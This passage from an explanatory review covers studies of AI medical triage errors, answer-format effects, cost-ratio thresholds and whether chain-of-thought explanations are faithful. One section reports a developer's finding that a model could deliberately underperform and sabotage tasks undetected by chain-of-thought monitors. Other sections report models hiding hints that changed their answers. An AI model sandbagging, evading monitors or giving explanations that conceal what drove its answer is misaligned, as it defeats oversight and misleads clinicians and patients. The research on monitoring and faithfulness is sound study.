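They then varied four non-medical details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, a remark from someone else about the symptoms, and an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance. Each detail had two settings, which made 16 conditions per vignette and 960 responses in all. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, choosing from monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes had one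 correct level, and half had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses (65%), it over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home, mostly suggesting a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. It was much more accurate at the two middle levels, with 93% accuracy for patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% for those who needed one within two days. The product seems to have been too cautious at the lowest of the four-level scale's three thresholds and not cautious enough at the highest. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few extreme cases, but they had no access to those data.

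The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the product under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. Its explanations in the asthma case mentioned that carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but also cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassurance.

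The product missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the miss rate to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose which illnesses to include. They also ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model.

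One reviewer, in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, objected that varying race, sex and circumstances rarely changed the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. The objection matters most for the emergencies, where 64 responses come from four texts. The result is still worrying for patients with worsening asthma because the product gave the wrong advice so consistently.

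Remarks by other people affected close calls. Some patients reported false reassurance, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious, and others reported a false alarm. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, 3.3% of recommendations differed from the baseline answer without such a remark, and 13.3% differed with one. The abstract describes the effect as family and friends playing down symptoms, and reports that most changes were towards less urgent care. Only 21 of the 40 changes were in that direction, and the 40 include eight that occurred without any remark. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. Remarks made no significant difference in the clear cases.

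The same vignettes also hint at ChatGPT Health's priorities. When the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, it chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. This is consistent with a high threshold for emergency referral, but it may also have underestimated the risks.

The researchers found another hidden threshold in the banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. The banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses to patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had considered taking pills, it appeared every time his message contained only his symptoms, but never when the message included normal test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Lowering the threshold would not be enough to fix the alert, because it responds to irrelevant information.

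OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. The reviewers had raised a similar concern about the prompts. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used one standard template and had not tested other wordings.

### Whether the answer format caused the errors

The template required the model to answer with one letter from A to D, rely only on the message, and choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether these rules changed the results.

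The first experiment tested five models on 17 new scenarios, presented either under the exam-style rules or as ordinary patient messages that the model could answer freely. Accuracy was 63.6% under the rules and 70.1% without them. A later test kept the content of an asthma case fixed, changed only the form of the answer, and counted how often each model recommended emergency care in 25 attempts.

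| Model | One letter, A to D | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models reliably made the correct recommendation when they didn't have to answer with a letter, but failed often or always when they did. The experiment was only a partial replication. Language models had written the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the diabetic patient was much sicker than the one in the original test. The broader comparison changed the models' standing instructions as well as the answer format. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

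The second experiment, which used the original 60 vignettes and six models, contradicted the first experiment's suggestion that free conversation solves the problem. The models gave an acceptable answer in 81.8% of responses to the original prompt. When a patient-style message replaced the structured case, accuracy was 78.7% with free answers and 84.4% with a required letter. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% with the patient-style message and free answers, and 21% with the patient-style message and a required letter.

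Part of the rise to 50% comes from the scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the two language models that scored the answers put same-day advice in the less urgent category. For an asthma patient whose breathing is getting worse, going to an afternoon appointment instead of the emergency department could still be decisive. The design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scorers classified it.

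About 60% of the free-text answers also made emergency care conditional on something the patient should check or report. This leaves the patient to decide, for example, whether their breathing is bad enough to need emergency care. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT told the user to sit down, listed many symptoms that would justify calling 911, and asked questions only at the end.

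Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on patient messages that revealed the facts in stages, and let the models answer in their own words. Even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models often recommended a level of care too early. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers did so. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the answers, so its tendencies may have affected the scores. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most triage errors come from forcing models to answer with a multiple-choice letter.

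A matched comparison with ChatGPT Health is possible only for the baseline version of each vignette, which has no remark and no obstacle to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the product under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that version, a rate of 25%. One answer per emergency is a weak basis for a rate, and at least one of the four answers was unusual. Across 16 versions of the case in which the asthma patient reported only symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department only in the baseline version.

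### Where the format effect arises inside a model

In the companion study *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (first released in May 2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined the internal activity of three small models with public parameters: Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They gave each model the same patient message with and without a closing instruction to choose a letter, then trained simple classifiers to recognise emergencies from the model's internal activity.

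While the models processed the patient's message, the classifiers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00). At the last position before the required answer letter, the AUROC fell to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, which is close to guessing. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into separate features. The medical features they had identified were active during the patient's message but inactive just before the letter, where features linked to the answer instructions dominated.

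They conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect are near the point where the model selects an answer. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. These models process text from left to right, so an instruction at the end cannot change the model's activity on earlier words, and some of the similarity between formats was inevitable. The AUROC also fell by about as much when no letter was required, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the fall alone cannot explain why the two formats led to different answers.

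The direction of the effect also varied. Free text raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points in the smaller Gemma and lowered it by 10 in the larger one. Qwen's accuracy fell by about 7 points, which could be due to chance. In the smaller Gemma, shuffling which letter stood for which level raised accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. When the researchers suppressed or amplified features associated with the format, at most two of 60 answers changed. They found signals that accompany the effect but did not show what causes it.

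The classifiers show that a model can contain information about urgency that its recommendation does not reflect. A wrong recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot detect the emergency, and researchers need a way to measure detection separately from recommendations.

### Recovering a cost ratio from a model's choices

Yamin and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, did this without access to any model's internals. They asked the model two questions about each case, in separate conversations. In the first, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning the consequences of a missed emergency or a false alarm. In the second, they asked for a yes or no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately.

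Over many cases, the pairs of answers show where the model switches from no to yes. If it usually refers patients above a stated probability of 25% and rarely below it, its choices fit a threshold *p\** of 25%. Turning the threshold formula round gives the implied cost ratio:

r = (1 − p*) / p*

Here the ratio is 3 to 1. Real choices are less tidy, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve. One standard way to write it is

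P(yes | p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − p*)))

where *k* measures how sharply the model switches. The method recovers only the ratio of the two costs, since doubling both would leave every decision unchanged. A single threshold accounted for roughly 80 to 100% of the decisions, depending on the model and the instructions.

The ratio recovered from a model's choices describes those choices but does not show that the model weighs missed emergencies against false alarms. The ratio also depends on the probabilities the model states. Suppose a model always states twice the true risk and refers patients when the stated risk is above 18.2%. That threshold implies a ratio of 4.5 to 1, but the true risk at that point is 9.1%, which implies a ratio of 10 to 1.

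The main analysis used 576 of the 960 cases from the ChatGPT Health test. It left out the 384 for which physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Of the remaining cases, 64 were emergencies and 512 were not. The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Each model ran at three settings that varied how much it reasoned before answering, from little or none to a lot.

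In the main comparison of four models at high reasoning, AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99. Yamin and colleagues infer that the models rank patients well and differ mostly in the trade-off they apply. This inference needs some caution because the 64 emergencies are the same asthma and ketoacidosis texts as before. AUROC was still high, between 0.88 and 0.94, in a broader set of 1,248 cases, where the researchers added the textbook emergencies and counted the borderline cases as emergencies. But clinicians wrote all of these cases, so the figures may not hold for patients' own messages.

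ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies in the main set, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. That rate counts only needless referrals to the emergency department, so it doesn't contradict the 65% over-triage rate for patients who could stay at home. The other models caught 94 to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%.

Even the worst combination of those figures would mean about 4 missed emergencies and 143 false alarms, compared with 33 and 51 for ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health would do better only if a missed emergency were less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold would be higher in real use, where emergencies are probably a smaller share of cases.

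The default weight given to missed emergencies relative to false alarms varied widely between models, and between reasoning settings of the same model. A developer who turns reasoning down to get faster answers could therefore unintentionally change how many emergencies the system misses. All the recovered defaults weighted missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms, which makes ChatGPT Health's behaviour harder to explain as a preference inherited from its underlying model. Its instructions or answer format may have raised the threshold for flagging an emergency. Or the model's risk estimates may have been too low, in which case even a cautious threshold would miss emergencies.

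Some differences between models have nothing to do with the trade-off. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer systems on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 had an under-triage rate of 4.7% and an over-triage rate of 5.3%, compared with 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. Changing the threshold normally reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a model with fewer of both is probably better at telling urgent cases from less urgent ones. However, the difference in over-triage was small enough to be due to chance. Among high-risk cases, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

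### Steering a model with a stated ratio

If the default ratio is unsuitable, a hospital could try stating a different one. Yamin and colleagues told the model in plain language how much more or less serious a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and compared each with the ratio they inferred from the model's choices.

| Model and setting | Response to the stated ratio |
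|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Followed it |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning | Stayed within a narrow range of thresholds |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at every setting | Moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at the extremes |

Stating the probability threshold directly, instead of the cost ratio, gave similar results. The failures among small models without reasoning are a problem for emergency use, where speed is a reason to choose them. A hospital could write its priorities into the instructions and see almost no change in the advice.

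The results for GPT-5-mini matter most for the dispute because it was reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. With reasoning on and a stated ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase. On the broader set of cases, the share rose by about 30%, and unnecessary referrals increased slightly. A lower threshold normally causes more false alarms, so a gain without more of them may mean that the instruction also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probability estimates.

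Most of the models stated poorly calibrated probabilities, even though they ranked patients well, so a threshold taken straight from the formula could be wrong for them. Yamin and colleagues propose finding the right setting from cases that local clinicians have reviewed. For each possible threshold, software would count the errors and choose the one that minimises

r × (missed emergencies) + (false alarms)

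This corrects the threshold at which the system acts and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It works as long as the model ranks cases well and the relationship between its stated risks and the true risks stays stable. A model update could disrupt either. Yamin and colleagues think a modest number of cases would be enough, but that may be optimistic where emergencies are rare. If one case in 50 is an emergency, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten.

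They also recommend that developers test models under a range of priorities, and that a system that has been given no priorities ask for them or apply a declared default that favours safety. Any duty to disclose the ratio would have to cover the model's actual behaviour as well as its instructions, because the two can differ widely.

### What can be known about the deployed product

A high threshold does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's failures. At the product's false-alarm rate of 10%, GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed it to catch more than 48% of the emergencies. No single weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms can close that gap, because changing the threshold only moves a system along the curve of results that its estimates make possible, and ChatGPT Health fell below that curve.

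Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied one consistent trade-off. The format of the questions could also explain the gap. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for a probability or a yes or no, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues had asked ChatGPT Health for an explanation, one of four letters and a confidence figure. The two illnesses in the main set may also have contributed, since the gap was much smaller on the broader set of cases.

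Only Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product itself. They showed that the January 2026 version, given their prompt, repeatedly advised a patient with a dangerous asthma attack to wait. It remains unclear from their results how often the product fails in real conversations, and whether the cause was its medical judgement, its threshold or the required letter.

The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows that changing the answer format in such a test can produce very different failure rates in other models. This is good reason to doubt 52% as a general measure of AI triage, but it cannot show that ChatGPT Health would have given safer advice in free text. The study of model internals is even less direct evidence, since its three small models may not work like GPT-5-mini.

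Yamin and colleagues come closest to separating the possible causes. GPT-5-mini's choices matched ChatGPT Health's published answers better than any other model's did, which supports using it as a stand-in. But the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer publicly accessible, and OpenAI has not disclosed its standing instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. Outsiders can therefore show that a high threshold would explain many of the missed emergencies, but not whether OpenAI chose that threshold or whether anyone there knew what it was.

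The explanations could all be partly right. For example, requiring a letter as the answer may raise the effective threshold by removing the option of conditional advice. To find out, someone would have to give the January version the same cases with different answer formats and different relative weights for missed emergencies and false alarms, and ask for a probability each time. OpenAI could run this experiment if it has kept that version.

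## Whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer

When ChatGPT Health advised the asthma patient to wait, one reason it gave was that the patient could still speak in full sentences. A reader can check whether such reasons are true and medically sound, but it is much harder to tell whether they produced the advice. If something else in the message produced it, a nurse could confirm every stated reason and still miss the error.

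Besides the model's stated reasons, people can examine links to the sources it retrieved, calculations that attribute the answer to parts of the input, and the model's internal activity. Written reasons are the easiest to get, but in recent tests they often omitted a cue that had changed the answer. Attribution and internal inspection can reveal some of what written reasons leave out, but they need computing time or access that a hospital may not have.

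### A triage note that gives the wrong reason

Suppose the woman with the headache arrives with her husband, who tells the nurse that she always gets headaches when she is stressed. Her pulse, blood pressure and temperature are normal. The model rates her at level 4 on the Emergency Severity Index and writes: "Alert, vital signs normal, suitable for routine assessment." The findings it lists are accurate, but a patient with a bleed around the brain can have normal vital signs.

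The hospital's technical staff later delete parts of the note to make different versions. They run each version 20 times because the model's answers vary. In this invented example, the model always assigns either level 4 or the more urgent level 2.

| What the note contains | Runs rated level 4 |
|---|---|
| Vital signs and the husband's remark | 16 of 20 |
| Vital signs only | 4 of 20 |
| The husband's remark only | 12 of 20 |
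| Neither | 2 of 20 |

Deleting the remark cuts the share of level 4 ratings from 80% to 20%, while deleting the vital signs cuts it only to 60%. The rating depended mostly on the remark, which the explanation leaves out. A nurse who checks the explanation finds that the vital signs are normal and accepts the rating. If the explanation had included the remark, she could have asked the woman whether this headache was like the others.

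### How researchers test faithfulness

A model's internal workings are difficult to interpret, so researchers usually test faithfulness through behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. The most common test resembles the experiment on the headache note. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with an added cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the explanation mentions the professor. The result is a rate:

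faithfulness rate = (answers that switched to the cued option and mention the cue) / (answers that switched to the cued option)

Some answers would match the cue even without it. In the headache example, the model chose level 4 in 16 runs with the remark and in 4 without it, so the remark accounts for about 12 of the 16. A careful test corrects for the other four, because an explanation shouldn't have to mention a cue that made no difference.

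A high rate of mentioning the inserted cue is less informative than a low one, because an explanation that mentions the professor may still omit other influences, and the test covers only the cues researchers thought to insert. During triage, nobody knows in advance which sentence to delete from the prompt to check whether it influenced the answer.

### What the written reasons leave out

Each token of a chain of thought becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the chain can shape the visible answer and reveal something about how the model reached it. But the original note stays in the input at every step. The husband's remark can therefore affect the rating directly, without appearing in the reasoning.

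*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the hint appeared in the chain of thought in only 25% of the relevant answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of those from DeepSeek-R1. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Both models are now old, and the questions came from general and scientific exams.

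*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026), the largest of the recent medical tests, found a wide gap between the chain of thought and the answer that users see. The researchers gave three models 8,627 medical questions and added one misleading sentence to each. Some sentences only asserted a wrong answer, while others gave a made-up clinical finding to support one. The researchers then checked the responses to 1,153 of the questions for mentions of the added sentence.

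| Model | Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | Visible answer left the assertion out | Chose the wrong option after a made-up finding | Visible answer left the finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73% | 73% | 63% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 93% | 43% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 87% | 21% | 52% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the made-up finding and appeared in fewer of the visible explanations. In the two models that expose their chains of thought, the chains mentioned the cue much more often than the visible explanations did, leaving it out in only 2 to 19% of cases. These rates include cases where the model kept its own answer, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. But when a visible answer didn't mention the assertion, the model had chosen the wrong option 61 to 88% of the time.

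The effect of the remark depended heavily on its source. GPT-5.4 became 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option when the added sentence attributed the assertion to an authority, 53 points when it named no source, and 4 points when it attributed the assertion to the patient. The model might also discount a husband's remark, although Linzmayer and Elhadad did not test relatives. If so, an AI scribe could make the remark more likely to mislead the model by shortening "her husband says these are her usual stress headaches" to "usual stress headaches", which names no source.

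*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of three commercial systems, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but chose the hinted option about as often as the others, so the mention would help a reader but would not make the answer safer. A line labelled "hint" in an exam is close to an instruction, and it is unclear whether a model would give a relative's opinion similar weight.

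Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of adding hints. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". A small Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 14 mostly small or older models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

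That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right to keep it. A doctor might also ignore a changed age if it didn't affect the diagnosis. The mountain sickness case is more troubling because the reasoning there still describes the patient from the original question.

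Outside medicine, Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 models with public parameters. In *Lie to Me*, the faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. A companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), covered 10,506 answers that matched a misleading hint. Of these, 55.4% had words related to the hint only in the chain of thought, 32.4% had them in both the chain and the visible answer, and 11.8% had them in neither. These percentages are approximate because Young searched for keywords such as "expert" and "source", which can appear for other reasons, and the search can miss paraphrases.

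### Reading a chain of thought within a minute

The chain of thought is ready when the answer is, but a chain of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Many chains are several times longer. Developers can train models to reason more briefly, mainly to save money. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, examined how this training affects the explanation.

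They measured faithfulness by asking whether the chain of thought for one case helped other AI models predict the answer to a similar case. If the predictors are right a share *a*₀ of the time without the chain and *a*₁ with it, the chain's contribution is

G = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

A score of 1 would mean that the chain removed every prediction error. The three original models scored between 0.30 and 0.38. After training for brevity, 11 of 15 versions scored significantly lower. In one of the exceptions, the chains shrank by 65% to about 350 tokens, which take a little over a minute to read, and the score rose slightly.

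Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. One original model almost always based its diabetes prediction on the patient's glucose level and gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After the training, it still gave glucose as the reason, but it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with prediabetic glucose levels and a quarter of its answers for patients with normal levels. A nurse reading the shorter text would see a clear, familiar reason, but the answers no longer reliably followed from it.

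In separate tests, including medical questions with a remark about what most colleagues believed, the shorter chains usually mentioned the influence about as often as the longer ones. A mention may take only a sentence, so a short chain can still include one. Mentions became less frequent when training had shortened the chains very heavily.

A second model could also save time by reading the chain of thought and alerting staff when something looks wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad tried this with a small OpenAI model that did not know which cue they had inserted. Given gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought and a description of typical warning signs, it caught 78% of the answers that the cue had corrupted and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. With only a visible answer, the best result was 32%. The researchers had developed the warning signs on the same data, so the model could do worse on new cases.

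Even at the better result, the monitor would raise many false alerts. If a misleading remark had corrupted 50 of 1,000 answers, the monitor would flag about 39 of those 50, along with about 48 sound answers. Staff would have to review about 87 cases to find the 39 corrupted ones.

A hospital that uses a leading commercial model usually can't run this check itself. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that the major providers withhold the full chain of thought, so hospital staff and their software can read only the visible response.

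### How readable GPT-6 Astra's reasoning remains

The companies read these chains to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of its chain of thought is less able to detect something about its behaviour. The accompanying model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

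OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and reported that it broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

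These results show that a chain of thought can become less informative from one model to the next, so a hospital that has tested one version would need to repeat the test after an update. However, the results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, and they do not measure how often Astra would leave a relative's remark out of a triage explanation.

Astra's design has raised a related concern because the model can leave no readable trace of work that another model might write out as a reasoning step. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, explains that Astra runs some of its computation repeatedly through the same block of layers without producing text between passes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible, and OpenAI's overview does not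 attribute the decrease in monitorability to the technique.

### Links to retrieved sources

Some systems search a collection of documents before they answer. A hospital could use its own guidelines, the patient's old notes or published research. The search software compares the question with stored passages and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The model then generates an answer with references to some of the passages.

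A link lets a reader check a claim without relying on the model's account of itself. If the answer cites a guideline on headaches, the nurse can see whether the guideline exists and supports the advice. The links come with the answer, and she can probably check one within a minute if it opens at the right paragraph, but she would not have time to check ten.

But the link shows only that a passage supports a claim, and the model might have given the same answer without that passage. In the headache example, a real guideline on vital signs could accompany a rating that depended on the husband. Deleting the passage and running the model several times can again test whether the passage affected the answer. The triage system with guidelines and past cases agreed well with experts, but that agreement does not show which passages affected a particular rating.

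The source can also be wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that clinicians sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. A link to the latest note would then be accurate but misleading. Similarly, a visible answer that mentions one of the made-up findings would warn a reader who knew it was false but might reassure one who didn't.

### Attribution to parts of the input

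Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. They change or remove parts and observe the result, much as the technical staff did with the headache note. Afolabi and colleagues name two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME creates many altered versions of one input and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. SHAP uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors.

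With only two parts, the calculation is short. Let *v* be the share of runs rated level 4. The contribution of the husband's remark is the average of what it adds to an empty note and what it adds when the vital signs are already there:

φ(remark) = ½ [v(remark) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(vital signs)]

φ(remark) = ½ (60 − 10) + ½ (80 − 20) = 55 percentage points

The same calculation gives 15 points for the vital signs. Together, the contributions account for the full rise from 10% to 80%. A nurse could read that result in seconds and learn what the written explanation left out.

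An explanation made by deleting sentences from a note and rerunning the model takes longer to produce. The sentences in a 20-sentence note can be kept or deleted in 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so practical methods test only a sample. Deleting one sentence at a time and running each version 20 times would take 400 runs. A system with enough computing power could do these runs simultaneously and finish within a minute, but a department that pays for each run might reserve the method for doubtful cases or later reviews.

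Deleting one sentence at a time can also mislead. If two sentences both suggest that the headache is harmless, deleting either may change nothing, and both would wrongly appear irrelevant. The same problem affects another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who asked the models to support each reasoning step with a quotation from the question, then removed the quotations one by one. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which suggests that many of the cited details were unnecessary. But an exam question often has several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model could rely on all of them without needing any particular one.

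Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing the quotations corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats this as evidence that models write their stated reasoning after reaching an answer. But the models had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so the correction rate comes from very few cases, which weakens the comparison. Overall accuracy fell slightly after the removals.

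Attribution shows which words influenced the answer, but not what the model has learnt about them. A high score for "stressed" could reflect a sensible link with tension headaches or a tendency to discount symptoms in distressed patients. The method also cannot highlight a fact that nobody recorded, such as how quickly the woman's pain came on.

### Inspection of internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can record the numbers it computes while processing a note. Some tools translate these numbers into written descriptions. A simple classifier, often called a probe, can detect signs of an emergency in these numbers. In the study of answer formats, probes did so even when the model's advice was wrong.

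A probe needs very little extra computation and produces a single number, which could appear alongside the answer and be read at a glance. A hospital could set an alarm to go off when the number is high but the recommended urgency is low.

That number would not explain the recommendation, because a probe can show that information about urgency is present without showing that the model uses it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite work that found a gap of 53 percentage points between what a small Qwen model's internal activity contained and what the model did. Four attempts to correct the behaviour by changing that activity did not work reliably.

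The tools that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used to separate features also failed to reproduce about 14% of the activity in two Gemma models and 34% in Qwen. The husband's remark could have influenced the rating through the activity they missed. To trace that influence, researchers would have to compare the model's activity with and without the remark, swap parts of that activity between the two runs and see whether the rating changed. This could help a developer after an incident, but a nurse could not do it while the patient waits. Customers of commercial models usually cannot access the internal activity.

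### Whether an explanation is needed

Given these limits, a hospital might decide to ignore explanations and rely on test results. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medicine already uses treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and that doctors can justify them by showing that they work. He wants careful evidence that an opaque system is accurate and reliable in a defined use.

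Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one would do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it in place of the model. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, and her objection is strongest where the data consist of meaningful measurements.

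In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue instead that current explanation methods can help developers examine a system's behaviour across many cases but cannot assure a doctor that a particular decision is sound. Like London, they would put more trust in thorough validation.

The disagreement is sharpest when a system has good overall results but nobody has tested it on cases like the one at hand. Suppose the hospital's model has performed well on thousands of ordinary arrivals, very few of whom had a bleed around the brain. If it rated all of the first *n* such patients correctly, the highest miss rate *q* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

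(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

With 30 patients and no misses, *q* is still almost 10%. Bringing it below 1% would take about 300 patients with a bleed, all rated correctly. Few departments could collect that many before they started using the system.

It is also hard to decide which cases are alike. Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment showed that the effect of a false statement can depend heavily on its stated source. The hospital might therefore learn little about a patient whose husband speaks for her from three hundred headache patients who came alone. London's standard still holds here, but it requires the hospital to admit that it lacks the evidence and to keep the model out of such decisions until the hospital has some.

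An explanation cannot supply the missing evidence, but it can give a nurse a reason to reject an answer. If the model writes that the patient is probably fine because her husband says so, the nurse has grounds to disregard the rating. If it cites normal vital signs, the nurse learns little about whether to trust the rating, because the model could write the same words even if the rating depended on what the husband said. This supports the warning by Ghassemi and colleagues about single cases, except that seeing a plainly bad reason is useful.

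Their distinction between one case and many also suggests a better use for attribution. If it showed that relatives' remarks strongly influenced the model's ratings across several hundred past notes, the hospital could test that weakness before the model rated another patient. People would read the explanations in advance, when they had time, and use them to choose which reliability tests to run.

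One advantage of Rudin's proposal is that a fixed headache score would show the nurse an empty box for speed of onset and would have no box for the husband's opinion. But its weights would also come from past patients, and a transparent formula can be wrong about an unusual patient. Someone would still have to enter the facts from a conversation. A language model could do this, with the nurse checking each entry, while the fixed score made the recommendation. This would give up some of the ability to interpret free text, which is the main attraction of a generative model.

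Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explainability is often irrelevant for weapons. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. For example, a close-in defence gun selects incoming missiles mainly by their speed and heading, and its crew need to know when it will work rather than why it picks a target. Wood accepts that some future systems will be truly opaque, but he thinks explanations of these will mostly help designers and fault investigators. Users will gain more from training closely with the weapons, much as handlers learn to work with animals. He also worries that commanders will treat an explanation as a formality and put less effort into that training.

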